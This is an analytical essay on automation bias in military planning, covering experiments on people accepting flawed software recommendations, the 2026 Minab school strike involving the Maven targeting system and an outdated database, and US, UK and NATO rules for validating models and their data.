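*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract, which calls this strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion". One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether people had been more careful because researchers were watching them. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study. But the sample was large, the participants were military and the software resembled real systems, so the result seriously challenges the assumption that people will rubber-stamp recommendations.

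The experiments show less about whether people correct errors, because they measured willingness to approve a strike, and refusing one is a mistake only if the recommendation was sound. The added detail made people trust the software about as much as they trusted an officer. That is an improvement if the details are right, but if one of them is wrong, the same explanation could lead people to accept the error.

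Simulations for the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that some people may go beyond distrusting a decision aid and ignore its data entirely. Researchers usually assume that people give the data at least some consideration. A planner who ignores the software avoids its errors but also misses whatever it gets right.

Other recent trials compare what teams produce rather than whether people correct a wrong recommendation. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes one at the Army's Command and General Staff College, where a 14-student staff did mission analysis by hand and two students did it with AI agents. Two students are far too few to measure how often people catch an agent's mistake. The Air Force's DASH sprints also scored finished plans and gave no count of the bad recommendations that crews rejected.

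### Thirty pilots and a storm over Texas

In the experiment closest to course-of-action planning, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the program filled in the fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the program also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared.

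One flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, had thunderstorms along much of the way. The program suggested an eastern route that ran between two severe storms. Its search had worked correctly, but it treated the weather forecast as certain. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged across the route.

The eastern route was chosen by four of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion, three of the ten who could ask for routes, and one of the ten who only sketched. *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning* reports that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

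How the pilots went wrong is better evidence than how many did. Nine of the ten who received the suggestion explored different kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not simply obeying the computer. Several worked out a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without giving much thought to how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. A military staff could easily do the same by finding a flaw in its own plan and adopting the software's plan by default.

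The recommendation also depended on the values assigned to the turbulence and rain limits. The default limits, meant to keep the flight smooth, allowed neither, and with them the program produced the eastern route, which passed between two thunderstorms. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it produced the western route. Twenty of the 30 pilots had the tool to change these limits.

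Tests of a decision aid for retargeting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles also showed signs of automation bias, and more automation again did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

### What makes people look harder

Sketching a route first seems to have protected the pilots, but some who sketched chose less efficient routes. On another flight, four of the ten who only sketched chose a southern detour that used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern route. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind map. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketched a route around the whole storm that used 24 percent more fuel than the western route. A military staff could reasonably compromise by drawing up a rough plan before seeing the software's, then using the software to look for a better one.

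Kahn and colleagues had every participant give an answer before hearing any advice. This may partly explain why so few followed wrong advice, but no group heard the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. None of these studies tested a delay on its own either. Hochfellner's proposal for compulsory pauses in planning exercises is sensible but still needs a trial.

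Explanations closed the gap in trust in the Israeli experiments, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. People who know little about AI are especially prone to this. The methods that worked best made people check the answer independently. An explanation drawn from the same data as the recommendation does not provide an independent check. If a solver's explanation for choosing a route is that the enemy's missiles hit only 10 percent of the time, the reader learns which number matters but not whether it is right.

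Kahn and colleagues also quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In DASH-3, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. At that rate, a reviewer would see about 32 viable plans for each unviable one and have little reason to stay alert.

Workload also matters. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) ran a command-and-control simulation that varied how much people trusted the automation and how busy they were. People who trusted it less used it less, but a heavy workload appeared to weaken this link. Daly also describes earlier research in which people used automated aids more as checking unreliable information became harder, regardless of how reliable the information was. A military staff with thousands of inputs to check and an order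 due by evening is in a similar position.

### Errors planted in the data

The cadets could check the AI's wrong answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide, and the pilots could check their program's wrong assumption about the weather by looking at a map of the storms. Kahn and colleagues left their hard trials out of the error count because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could confirm by eye whether the AI was right. An officer who reviews a payoff, or an estimate of what the enemy wants, can never confirm it by eye either.

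Biros, George and Zmud (2005), in *Inside the Fence*, ran a field experiment in which they planted errors in the data of a computer system that professionals depended on for their work, and measured who found them. Traditional classroom training had no effect on whether people noticed the errors. Warning people that the data might be poor helped, and combining a warning with training just before the task helped more. But that combination also led people to report more errors that were not there, and the best detectors found only 25 percent of the manipulated data.

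Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when most of the data is right. In the earlier scenario, 30 of 3,000 inputs were wrong. Suppose reviewers flag a quarter of the wrong inputs and 2 percent of the correct ones (the 2 percent is an invented figure). The staff would have to investigate seven or eight real errors and about 59 correct values, and 22 or 23 errors would remain.

A few years earlier, *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* (Autrey, 2001) tested training meant to help people detect manipulated information in an Air Force command-and-control simulation. Participants ran one simulation, received training based on a theory of how people deceive each other in conversation, and then ran another. The results were inconclusive, and Autrey concluded that such training has to be specific to the system and the subject. This seems right,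 since an officer cannot learn a particular missile's range from a general warning about deception.

People who know their data well can do much better. Klein (2007), in *Detection and correction of data errors*, found that consulting actuaries, who calculate pension costs, were effective at detecting errors in the records they used. Whether they caught an error also depended on their incentives and on whether the error was large enough to matter. An actuary knows what a normal pension file looks like, and an intelligence officer may know an enemy brigade equally well, but someone who receives the brigade as a row in a simulator's database does not have that knowledge.

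Klein (2001), in *Detecting errors in data*, argued that people's beliefs about how common errors are also affect how well they find them, at least when those beliefs come from direct experience. A headquarters could provide that experience by planting a few wrong ranges and hit probabilities in its exercise data and telling the staff afterwards which ones they missed. This would probably help more than a lecture on automation bias, and it would show the commander what share of the planted errors the staff caught.

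The errors planted in Biros and colleagues' experiment were also easier to catch than a questionable payoff, because a reviewer with enough time might find the correct version of an altered record. A payoff is a judgement, so it has no correct version to find. Reviewers who miss three-quarters of false facts are unlikely to do better with questionable judgements, though none of these experiments measured that.

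### A correct speed from a wrong weight

Aviation has a long record of accidents in which a computer calculated correctly from wrong input. Before take-off, an airline crew enters the aircraft's weight into a program that calculates the speed at which to lift the nose. At Halifax, Canada, in 2004, the crew of an MK Airlines Boeing 747 used far too low a weight. FlightGlobal reports that the program returned a correspondingly low speed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 155 knots, and everyone in the crew died.

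The speed an aircraft needs for take-off rises roughly with the square root of its weight. If the crew enters a weight one-third too low, the calculated speed is about 18 percent too low. That speed would be normal for a lighter 747, so it does not look wrong.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* lists 31 such accidents and incidents between 1989 and mid-2009. Crews had used the wrong figure, mistyped it, failed to update it or left something out. SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff* notes several cases in which the crew entered the aircraft's weight without fuel instead of its take-off weight. These cases show that trained people with a strong interest in the result can miss a wrong input. Because they include only errors that came to light, we can't tell from them how many others crews caught before take-off.

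*FMS Data Input Errors*, a text on aircraft flight management systems, points out that crews often check their data by comparing one item at a time. If two documents contain the same wrong weight, this check misses the error. A better check tests whether the figures are consistent with each other. FlightGlobal describes two versions. In one, software warns the crew about inconsistent figures as they enter them, and in the other, it monitors the aircraft's performance during take-off.

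Military planners could copy the first version for much of their capability data. If a table gives a cruise missile a speed of 800 kilometers an hour, fuel for one hour and a range of 1,500 kilometers, at least one figure is wrong, and a simple program can detect the contradiction. The second version is harder to copy because a pilot can abandon a take-off, while a brigade that discovers a wrong hit probability in combat has already lost vehicles.

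No physical law connects payoffs to one another. The nearest equivalent is to show the commander what trades the numbers imply. A commander may have no opinion on whether a bridge should score 4 or 6, but will probably object if told that, under the model, taking the bridge half a day sooner is worth giving up a tank company.

Many people also share responsibility for the numbers. *Performance Data Errors in Air Carrier Operations* describes how take-off data pass through several groups of employees, who use both computers and paper, before reaching the cockpit. Because pilots handle the data last, it is easy to treat every error as a pilot's typing mistake. A planner who approves a simulator's inputs is similarly at the end of a long chain and often doesn't know who supplied each number.

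### Numbers from one's own staff

People may question a value less when a colleague supplied it. The Israeli experiments support this most directly, because participants acted more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the software. If the same preference applies to planning data, an officer who would question a missile range proposed by an AI agent might accept it from the intelligence section, even if the section took it from the same outdated report the AI agent used.

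The other evidence is mixed. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers almost alike, although they didn't know the human analyst, who was only a label on a screen. In *Task performance under deceptive conditions* (2005), 108 people in teams of three planned air strikes in a game that gave team members different goals. Teams that met face to face perceived less deception than teams that used text chat. This fits the idea that people lower their guard with colleagues in the room, but the study measured how much deception players perceived, not whether they found false information.

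In the Israeli study, the preference for human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Attaching a source to every number might therefore help a staff judge the numbers more equally, whoever supplied them. The staff would still need someone who knew enough to recognize an out-of-date source.

None of these studies gave planners a plan that looked sound but was computed from one wrong value, and then varied who had supplied that value. Such an experiment would be simple to run. One group would see a wrong hit probability attributed to its own intelligence officer, another would see the same number attributed to the software, and the researchers would count how many people in each group questioned it. If the true shares who questioned it were 25 and 40 percent, about 150 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The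 Israeli researchers recruited more than six times that total of about 300 people.

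## The Maven system in the 2026 Iran campaign: how inputs were reviewed

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. An American military database still listed the building as part of a naval base. Targeting settles only what to hit and with which weapon, so it is a narrower task than comparing whole plans. But the Minab case shows how a military at war reviewed data that people had maintained for years, which the experiments could not show.

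The Pentagon named the campaign Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for the Middle East, ran it with the help of software called Maven Smart System.

### What Maven does

Maven came out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main developer. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets, and people check the labels. Once a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by criteria such as time, distance and fuel. Users can also ask questions about the data in ordinary English through Anthropic's language model Claude.

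This ranking takes the target as given. If the database lists a school as a barracks, Maven can still calculate correctly which weapon would reach it soonest.

According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They also write that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is a separate claim from the CSIS figure for targets struck. The New York Times (2026), however, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

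Many of the targets predated the campaign. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. It is therefore unclear how many of the first day's targets were first suggested by software. Little can be inferred from the pace of strikes about how long people had to check each target, since they could have checked older ones before the campaign began.

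### What is established about Minab

The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but American responsibility is about as certain as it can be without a published finding. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting. The other evidence is stronger. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. In March, officials told The New York Times that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault.

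The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, while Iranian state media reported 182. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) quotes the mission's view that leaving the database out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

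The public knows about that database only through journalists and unnamed officials. The building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times, writes that CENTCOM officers nevertheless created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data.

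The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

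According to the same article, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the entrances and the play area already existed. The old pictures probably showed enough to raise doubt, though newer ones might have prompted another look.

In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, as The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports. Even if he is right, the entry for the building was outdated, which probably meant that nobody had to weigh the missiles against the children. With a correct entry, a commander would have had to do so, and might have chosen another hour or aim point.

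### Where someone could have caught the entry

Several people handle a target between the intelligence record and the launch, and CENTCOM's planners had at least one direct warning during that process. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform planners use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

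Another check, called target vetting, tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

| Step | What people check | How they could catch an outdated entry | What reports say about Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence record** | What a site is used for and where its boundaries lie | An analyst notices new walls or entrances | One did, but the note never reached the target database |
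| **Nomination** | Whether a site belongs on the strike list | An alert shows that the intelligence is old | Commanders bypassed the alerts |
| **Vetting (optional)** | Whether the intelligence is accurate | Analysts compare the entry with other sources | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| **Legal review** | Whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm is not excessive | A lawyer asks for recent evidence of how people use the building | The target file is unpublished |
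| **Approval** | Whether to strike | The commander refuses targets with old evidence | Commanders approved the strike |
| **Damage assessment** | What the weapon hit | Analysts find the error afterwards | Early stages pointed to US responsibility within a week |

Several of these checks can fail together. Four reviewers who each have an independent 50 percent chance of catching an outdated entry will all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If all four rely only on the entry itself, the last three add almost no protection. Airline crews face the same problem when they compare two documents that contain the same wrong weight. Senator Kaine, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). If that is accurate, the military reviewed the entry without using the evidence that contradicted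 it.

Lawyers are particularly poorly placed to catch errors in the target file. They can judge whether a naval barracks is a lawful target, but if the file lists a school as a barracks, even a careful legal opinion will rest on that mistake.

The alerts were a better safeguard because they flagged data that might be out of date, but they didn't identify which buildings had changed. If most of the Iranian targets carried an alert, commanders would have learned little from it about Minab in particular. They would have had to get analysts to recheck the whole list, or at least the buildings where civilians might be, and leave unchecked targets out of the first wave.

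After the strike, the military was slow to use what it learned. The damage assessment has a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. A separate investigation may be a good way to keep an inquiry independent, but the campaign had about a month left when the first two stages ended, and officers choosing new targets could have used the findings.

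### Whether AI had a part

Accounts of AI's role changed during the year. In March, officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in the Iran school strike, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the New York Times report. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

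In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several contributing causes of the school strike, including flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this account, though its headline overstates AI's role by presenting it as the only cause. In October, according to Crust News, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

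The two accounts are compatible. People maintained the record and failed to correct it, which supports the earlier account. Planners may also have skipped a check because they trusted Maven. "Overreliance" could mean that they took a building's presence on Maven's map as confirmation that it was military, or that they let software compare sources that analysts used to compare by hand. Better training might fix the first problem, while the second might need more analysts. AI's contribution remains unknown without the review's reasoning.

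The school could have got onto the list without any AI. Dolos suggests in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that the building was added to a contingency plan for war with Iran while it was still a military site, and stayed there. This is an inference, but it fits the dates. It doesn't explain why no later check removed the building.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. That record is probably irrelevant to the mistake at Minab, which was about what a building was used for. A model that detected every building perfectly could still have left the old label in place.

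### Speed and the time to check

The military argues first that Maven saves staff time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March that his people had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Cooper says AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, which helps US forces move before an enemy can react. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

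CSIS is right that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigor, as Cukor's figures show. Suppose a batch of targets takes 97 hours of collection and 3 of analysis, and software cuts collection to 7 hours. Each batch then takes 10 hours instead of 100, so the same staff can handle ten times as many targets and still spend 3 hours analyzing each batch.

However, if the error rate stays the same, ten times as many targets will include ten times as many outdated entries. At a hypothetical rate of 1 percent, 100 targets a day would include one wrong building, and 1,000 would include ten. To keep the number of wrong strikes from rising, the staff would have to use some of the time it saved to check the records.

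Critics doubt that this happens. Defense One argues that Minab shows Maven moving the process faster than people can validate the steps. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. Their warning concerned AI-enabled decisions in general and does not establish what happened at Minab. Kane and Chaudhry add that a language model's fluent recommendations, with exact coordinates, can encourage automation bias, and that the Pentagon's use of models has grown faster than its capacity to evaluate them.

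A staff shortage may have mattered as much as the lack of time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The published evidence supports Shanahan's criticism better than the claim that Maven left no time to check. The entry had been wrong for about ten years, an analyst had questioned it seven years before the strike, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. But the demand for so many targets on the first day gave commanders a reason to bypass the alerts, and Maven made it practical to strike that many.

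### Changes to Maven, and NATO's version

By September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more publicly available information and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

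A comparison with public maps would have had a good chance of catching the Minab entry. But Maven cannot correct the official databases. Unless someone enters each correction there, another headquarters could use the old entry in its own plan. The analyst's 2019 note had similarly stayed in a separate tool. Commanders can also bypass a new flag, as they bypassed the old alerts, unless the procedure holds the target back until someone has resolved the flag.

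NATO has adopted its own Maven Smart System, which it declared fully operational in August 2026 after tests across its operational headquarters. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people used it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. Exercises can show whether a headquarters works faster with the software. But if the organizers invent the enemy, they also invent the target records, so the exercise doesn't test whether NATO's real records are up to date.

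## Rules on who must validate a model and its data

The US Defense Department's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), usually cited as DoDI 5000.61, sets rules for checking the models, simulations and "associated data" that support the department's decisions. The current 12-page version replaced one from 2009.

Its two main requirements are that the department's organizations verify and validate a model and its data throughout their life, and that they accredit both for a specific intended use. So if the Army accredits a simulator for comparing tank designs, a division that wants to use it to compare attack plans needs a new accreditation.

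### Who validates what

The instruction divides the work among "components", which include the services, the defense agencies and combatant commands such as CENTCOM. The component that orders or modifies a model must make sure someone verifies and validates it. The component that uses the model must accredit it for that use. If a contractor builds a campaign simulator for the Air Force, and Indo-Pacific Command uses it for planning, the Air Force must make sure the simulator is verified and validated, and Indo-Pacific Command is responsible for the decision to rely on it.

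The instruction names specific authorities for the forces and terrain in a model. The table shows how the instruction's wording applies to the kinds of inputs a planning model needs.

| Input | Who decides whether it is accurate |
|---|---|
| **Hit probability of a US Navy missile** | The Navy, at least in models that several components share |
| **Range of a Chinese missile** | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) |
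| **Whether armor can cross a riverbed** | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain, though without the title of final authority |
| **How many wounded a field hospital can treat** | The Defense Health Agency |
| **How a Red commander reacts** | Probably the DIA, if a reaction counts as part of "non-U.S. forces and capabilities" |
| **What holding a bridge is worth** | Nobody |

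It makes sense for the Navy to judge figures about its own missile, since it has the test results. But the Navy also has an interest in the missile looking good, and the instruction doesn't require validators to be independent of developers. The DIA has no such interest in a Chinese missile, but its expertise doesn't guarantee accurate figures, given the outdated DIA data behind the Minab strike.

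The record-keeping rules are better. They require a written record of each model's version, intended use, pass criteria, assumptions and limitations, the source and date of its data, and who made the accreditation decision. A staff officer who doubted a number could look up where it came from and how old it was.

The instruction is less demanding about uncertainty. It treats methods for measuring it as a supplement to the basic evidence, so a model can pass with a single hit probability of 0.6, with no indication that the true figure might be 0.4.

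Other rules add detail for particular users. The U.S. Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025), a major revision of the service's regulation, updated its accreditation policy and set up registries of models. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for models used in weapons tests, issued by the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Older DOT&E guidance required the agency running a test to assess the model for itself, under a plan DOT&E had agreed to in advance. DoDI 5000.61 assigns no outside reviewer of that kind to planning models.

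### Numbers entered during an operation

In the earlier two-route example, a planner told the solver that the short route was worth 6 points and that Red's missiles would hit 10 percent of the time. If the planner enters those numbers at night, in the middle of a campaign, it is not clear that the instruction applies to the numbers.

Read literally, the instruction covers the planner's numbers. The planner's headquarters belongs to a component, the numbers support a decision, and the text has no exemption for operations or urgent work. Even a payoff matrix fits the definition of a model, which includes any "mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of a process. The decision matrix on a staff's whiteboard arguably fits it too. Nobody is likely to enforce the rule that far, and the instruction lets components adjust their effort to the risk involved.

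Validators must compare a model and its data with what the instruction calls a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the subject. The 6 points, unlike the hit probability, have no referent. The instruction never mentions preferences, weights or expert judgement. Its examples of intended uses are decisions about fielding equipment and studies of trade-offs, which suggests that its writers had in mind analysts who have months to do their work.

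On the most reasonable reading, the instruction covers facts a staff enters during an operation but gives no workable procedure for validating payoffs. Even for those facts, a staff will rarely have time for a formal validation.

Accrediting a model in advance could still help. An accreditation agent gathers evidence for the official who approves the model. In the two-route game, an agent could work out months earlier that the recommendation changes at a hit probability of 0.2. Blue should always take the short route below that figure, and only half the time above it. A planner who enters 0.15 would then know how close that estimate is to the threshold.

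That threshold depends on the payoffs, however. It equals the difference between the values of the two routes divided by the 10 points that a hit subtracts, or (6 − 4)/10. If the commander values the short route at only 5, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the planner's 0.15 is now above the threshold instead of below it. The agent therefore can't just print "0.2" in a manual. The software has to recalculate the threshold whenever someone changes a payoff, which is easy to program if the agent makes it a condition of approval.

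### Britain's named officers

Britain's rule focuses on the people who run AI projects. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defense project that includes AI. Its foreword cites operational planning as an example of work that AI can make faster and more rigorous, so a planning agent built on a language model is clearly covered. An ordinary game solver is covered only if the ministry counts it as AI. Britain has a separate policy, JSP 939, for modeling and simulation.

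Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, large defense organizations have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The document requires another nominated person to ensure that everyone who works with AI has suitable qualifications and experience, and to consult the senior officer about training. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which summarizes the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), every major organization in the ministry has appointed its senior officer.

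A planner with doubts about a tool therefore has someone to call. This is an advantage over the American instruction, where the responsible official may differ from model to model and the planner has to find the record first. But a senior officer who oversees all the AI in the Royal Navy won't see the individual hit probabilities that a staff enters.

The British rule is also less firm than it looks. Its cover note calls the requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This is realistic, but a headquarters could use a planning agent for some time before meeting every "must". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, later ministry guidance, the AIPH, treats AI risks as something to manage throughout a system's life.

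### Why the weapons directive leaves out planning aids

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons, though people often cite it as the American rule on human control of military AI. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, don't need that review but must still go through rigorous testing.

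The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A tool that compares courses of action doesn't fire weapons, so the directive doesn't apply to it.

It is harder to tell whether the testing rules cover software that ranks targets. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapon systems that bring possible targets to an operator's attention or rank selected targets by priority. If a ranking program is part of a weapon system, the rules apply. If the same program runs in a separate map application, they probably don't, even though it can make the same mistakes.

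Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs" that could contribute to a failure. The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and for new tests when the software changes. The same protections would help military planners, such as a staff that relies on a table of enemy missile ranges.

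CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. It would extend the rule to "any agent operating inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill". Taken literally, that includes a planning agent, since plans lead to strikes. But CSIS's proposed definition still applies only to software that can select and engage targets without a human operator. It would exclude a tool whose plans go to a commander for approval, even if the commander approves them with little thought.

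A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and no new version appears to be public yet.

Two reporting requirements give Congress some information about autonomous weapons, but neither covers planning software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and give reasons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

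### Testing as a "blocker"

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum of January 9, with planning among its priorities. The Agent Network project is to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another project, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up simulation.

The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. It calls for the latest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

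DoDI 5000.61 appears to be a requirement the board can waive, because it rests on the department's own authority. The under secretary for research and engineering issues the instruction and also sets up the board, so one official controls both the validation rule and the body that could waive it. The memorandum doesn't mention the instruction, and the published documents don't show that the board has waived it. Still, a program manager who finds validation slow can now take the complaint to the board.

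The strategy's measures of success also favor speed. The lead projects report monthly on how fast they deploy and update their tools, and usage and "mission impact" are to guide future funding. Mission impact could include a count of wrong recommendations, but the memorandum doesn't require one. A team that spends a week checking a doubtful figure for a missile's range will look slower in its monthly report.

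The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, gives more space to testing. It calls for rapid adoption but also for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", and it requires the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods within 120 days, by October 3. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", a definition that a solver meets even if it correctly computes the best route from a wrong hit probability.

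Under its accountability clause, commanders "remain responsible and accountable" only for specific obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The clause does not cover whether a commander checked the assumptions behind a plan.

Congress may also add requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, which the committee finished in June. The draft would require the systems it covers to record target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The central record could be very useful if it included planning tools. When a staff catches a wrong value before an order goes out, that is a near miss, and other headquarters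 may be using the same value.

The draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would probably leave it with fewer people to test more systems. The Arms Control Association reports that the House version of the bill is less detailed and that it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would be in the final law.

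### Speed and evaluation

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay is also risky. The January memorandum describes military AI as a race and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats barriers to testing and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

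An invented example shows the force of this argument. Suppose an agent writes scenarios with 3,000 inputs each and gets 2 percent of them wrong, while a newer model gets 1 percent wrong. If a headquarters builds ten scenarios a month and waits four months for the new model to pass its evaluation, it will have 1,200 more wrong inputs than if it had switched at once. The wait is justified only if the evaluation finds a serious problem. It might, because one wrong hit probability that decides the route can do more harm than a few hundred wrong speeds for fuel trucks.

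There is also evidence that some approvals take longer than they need to. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, found that the main obstacles to using such software with allies are political or bureaucratic. NATO's version of Maven got its first security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while the process can take 18 months on American networks. But this accreditation concerns whether software is secure enough to connect to a network, so a planning tool could pass even if all its payoffs were wrong.

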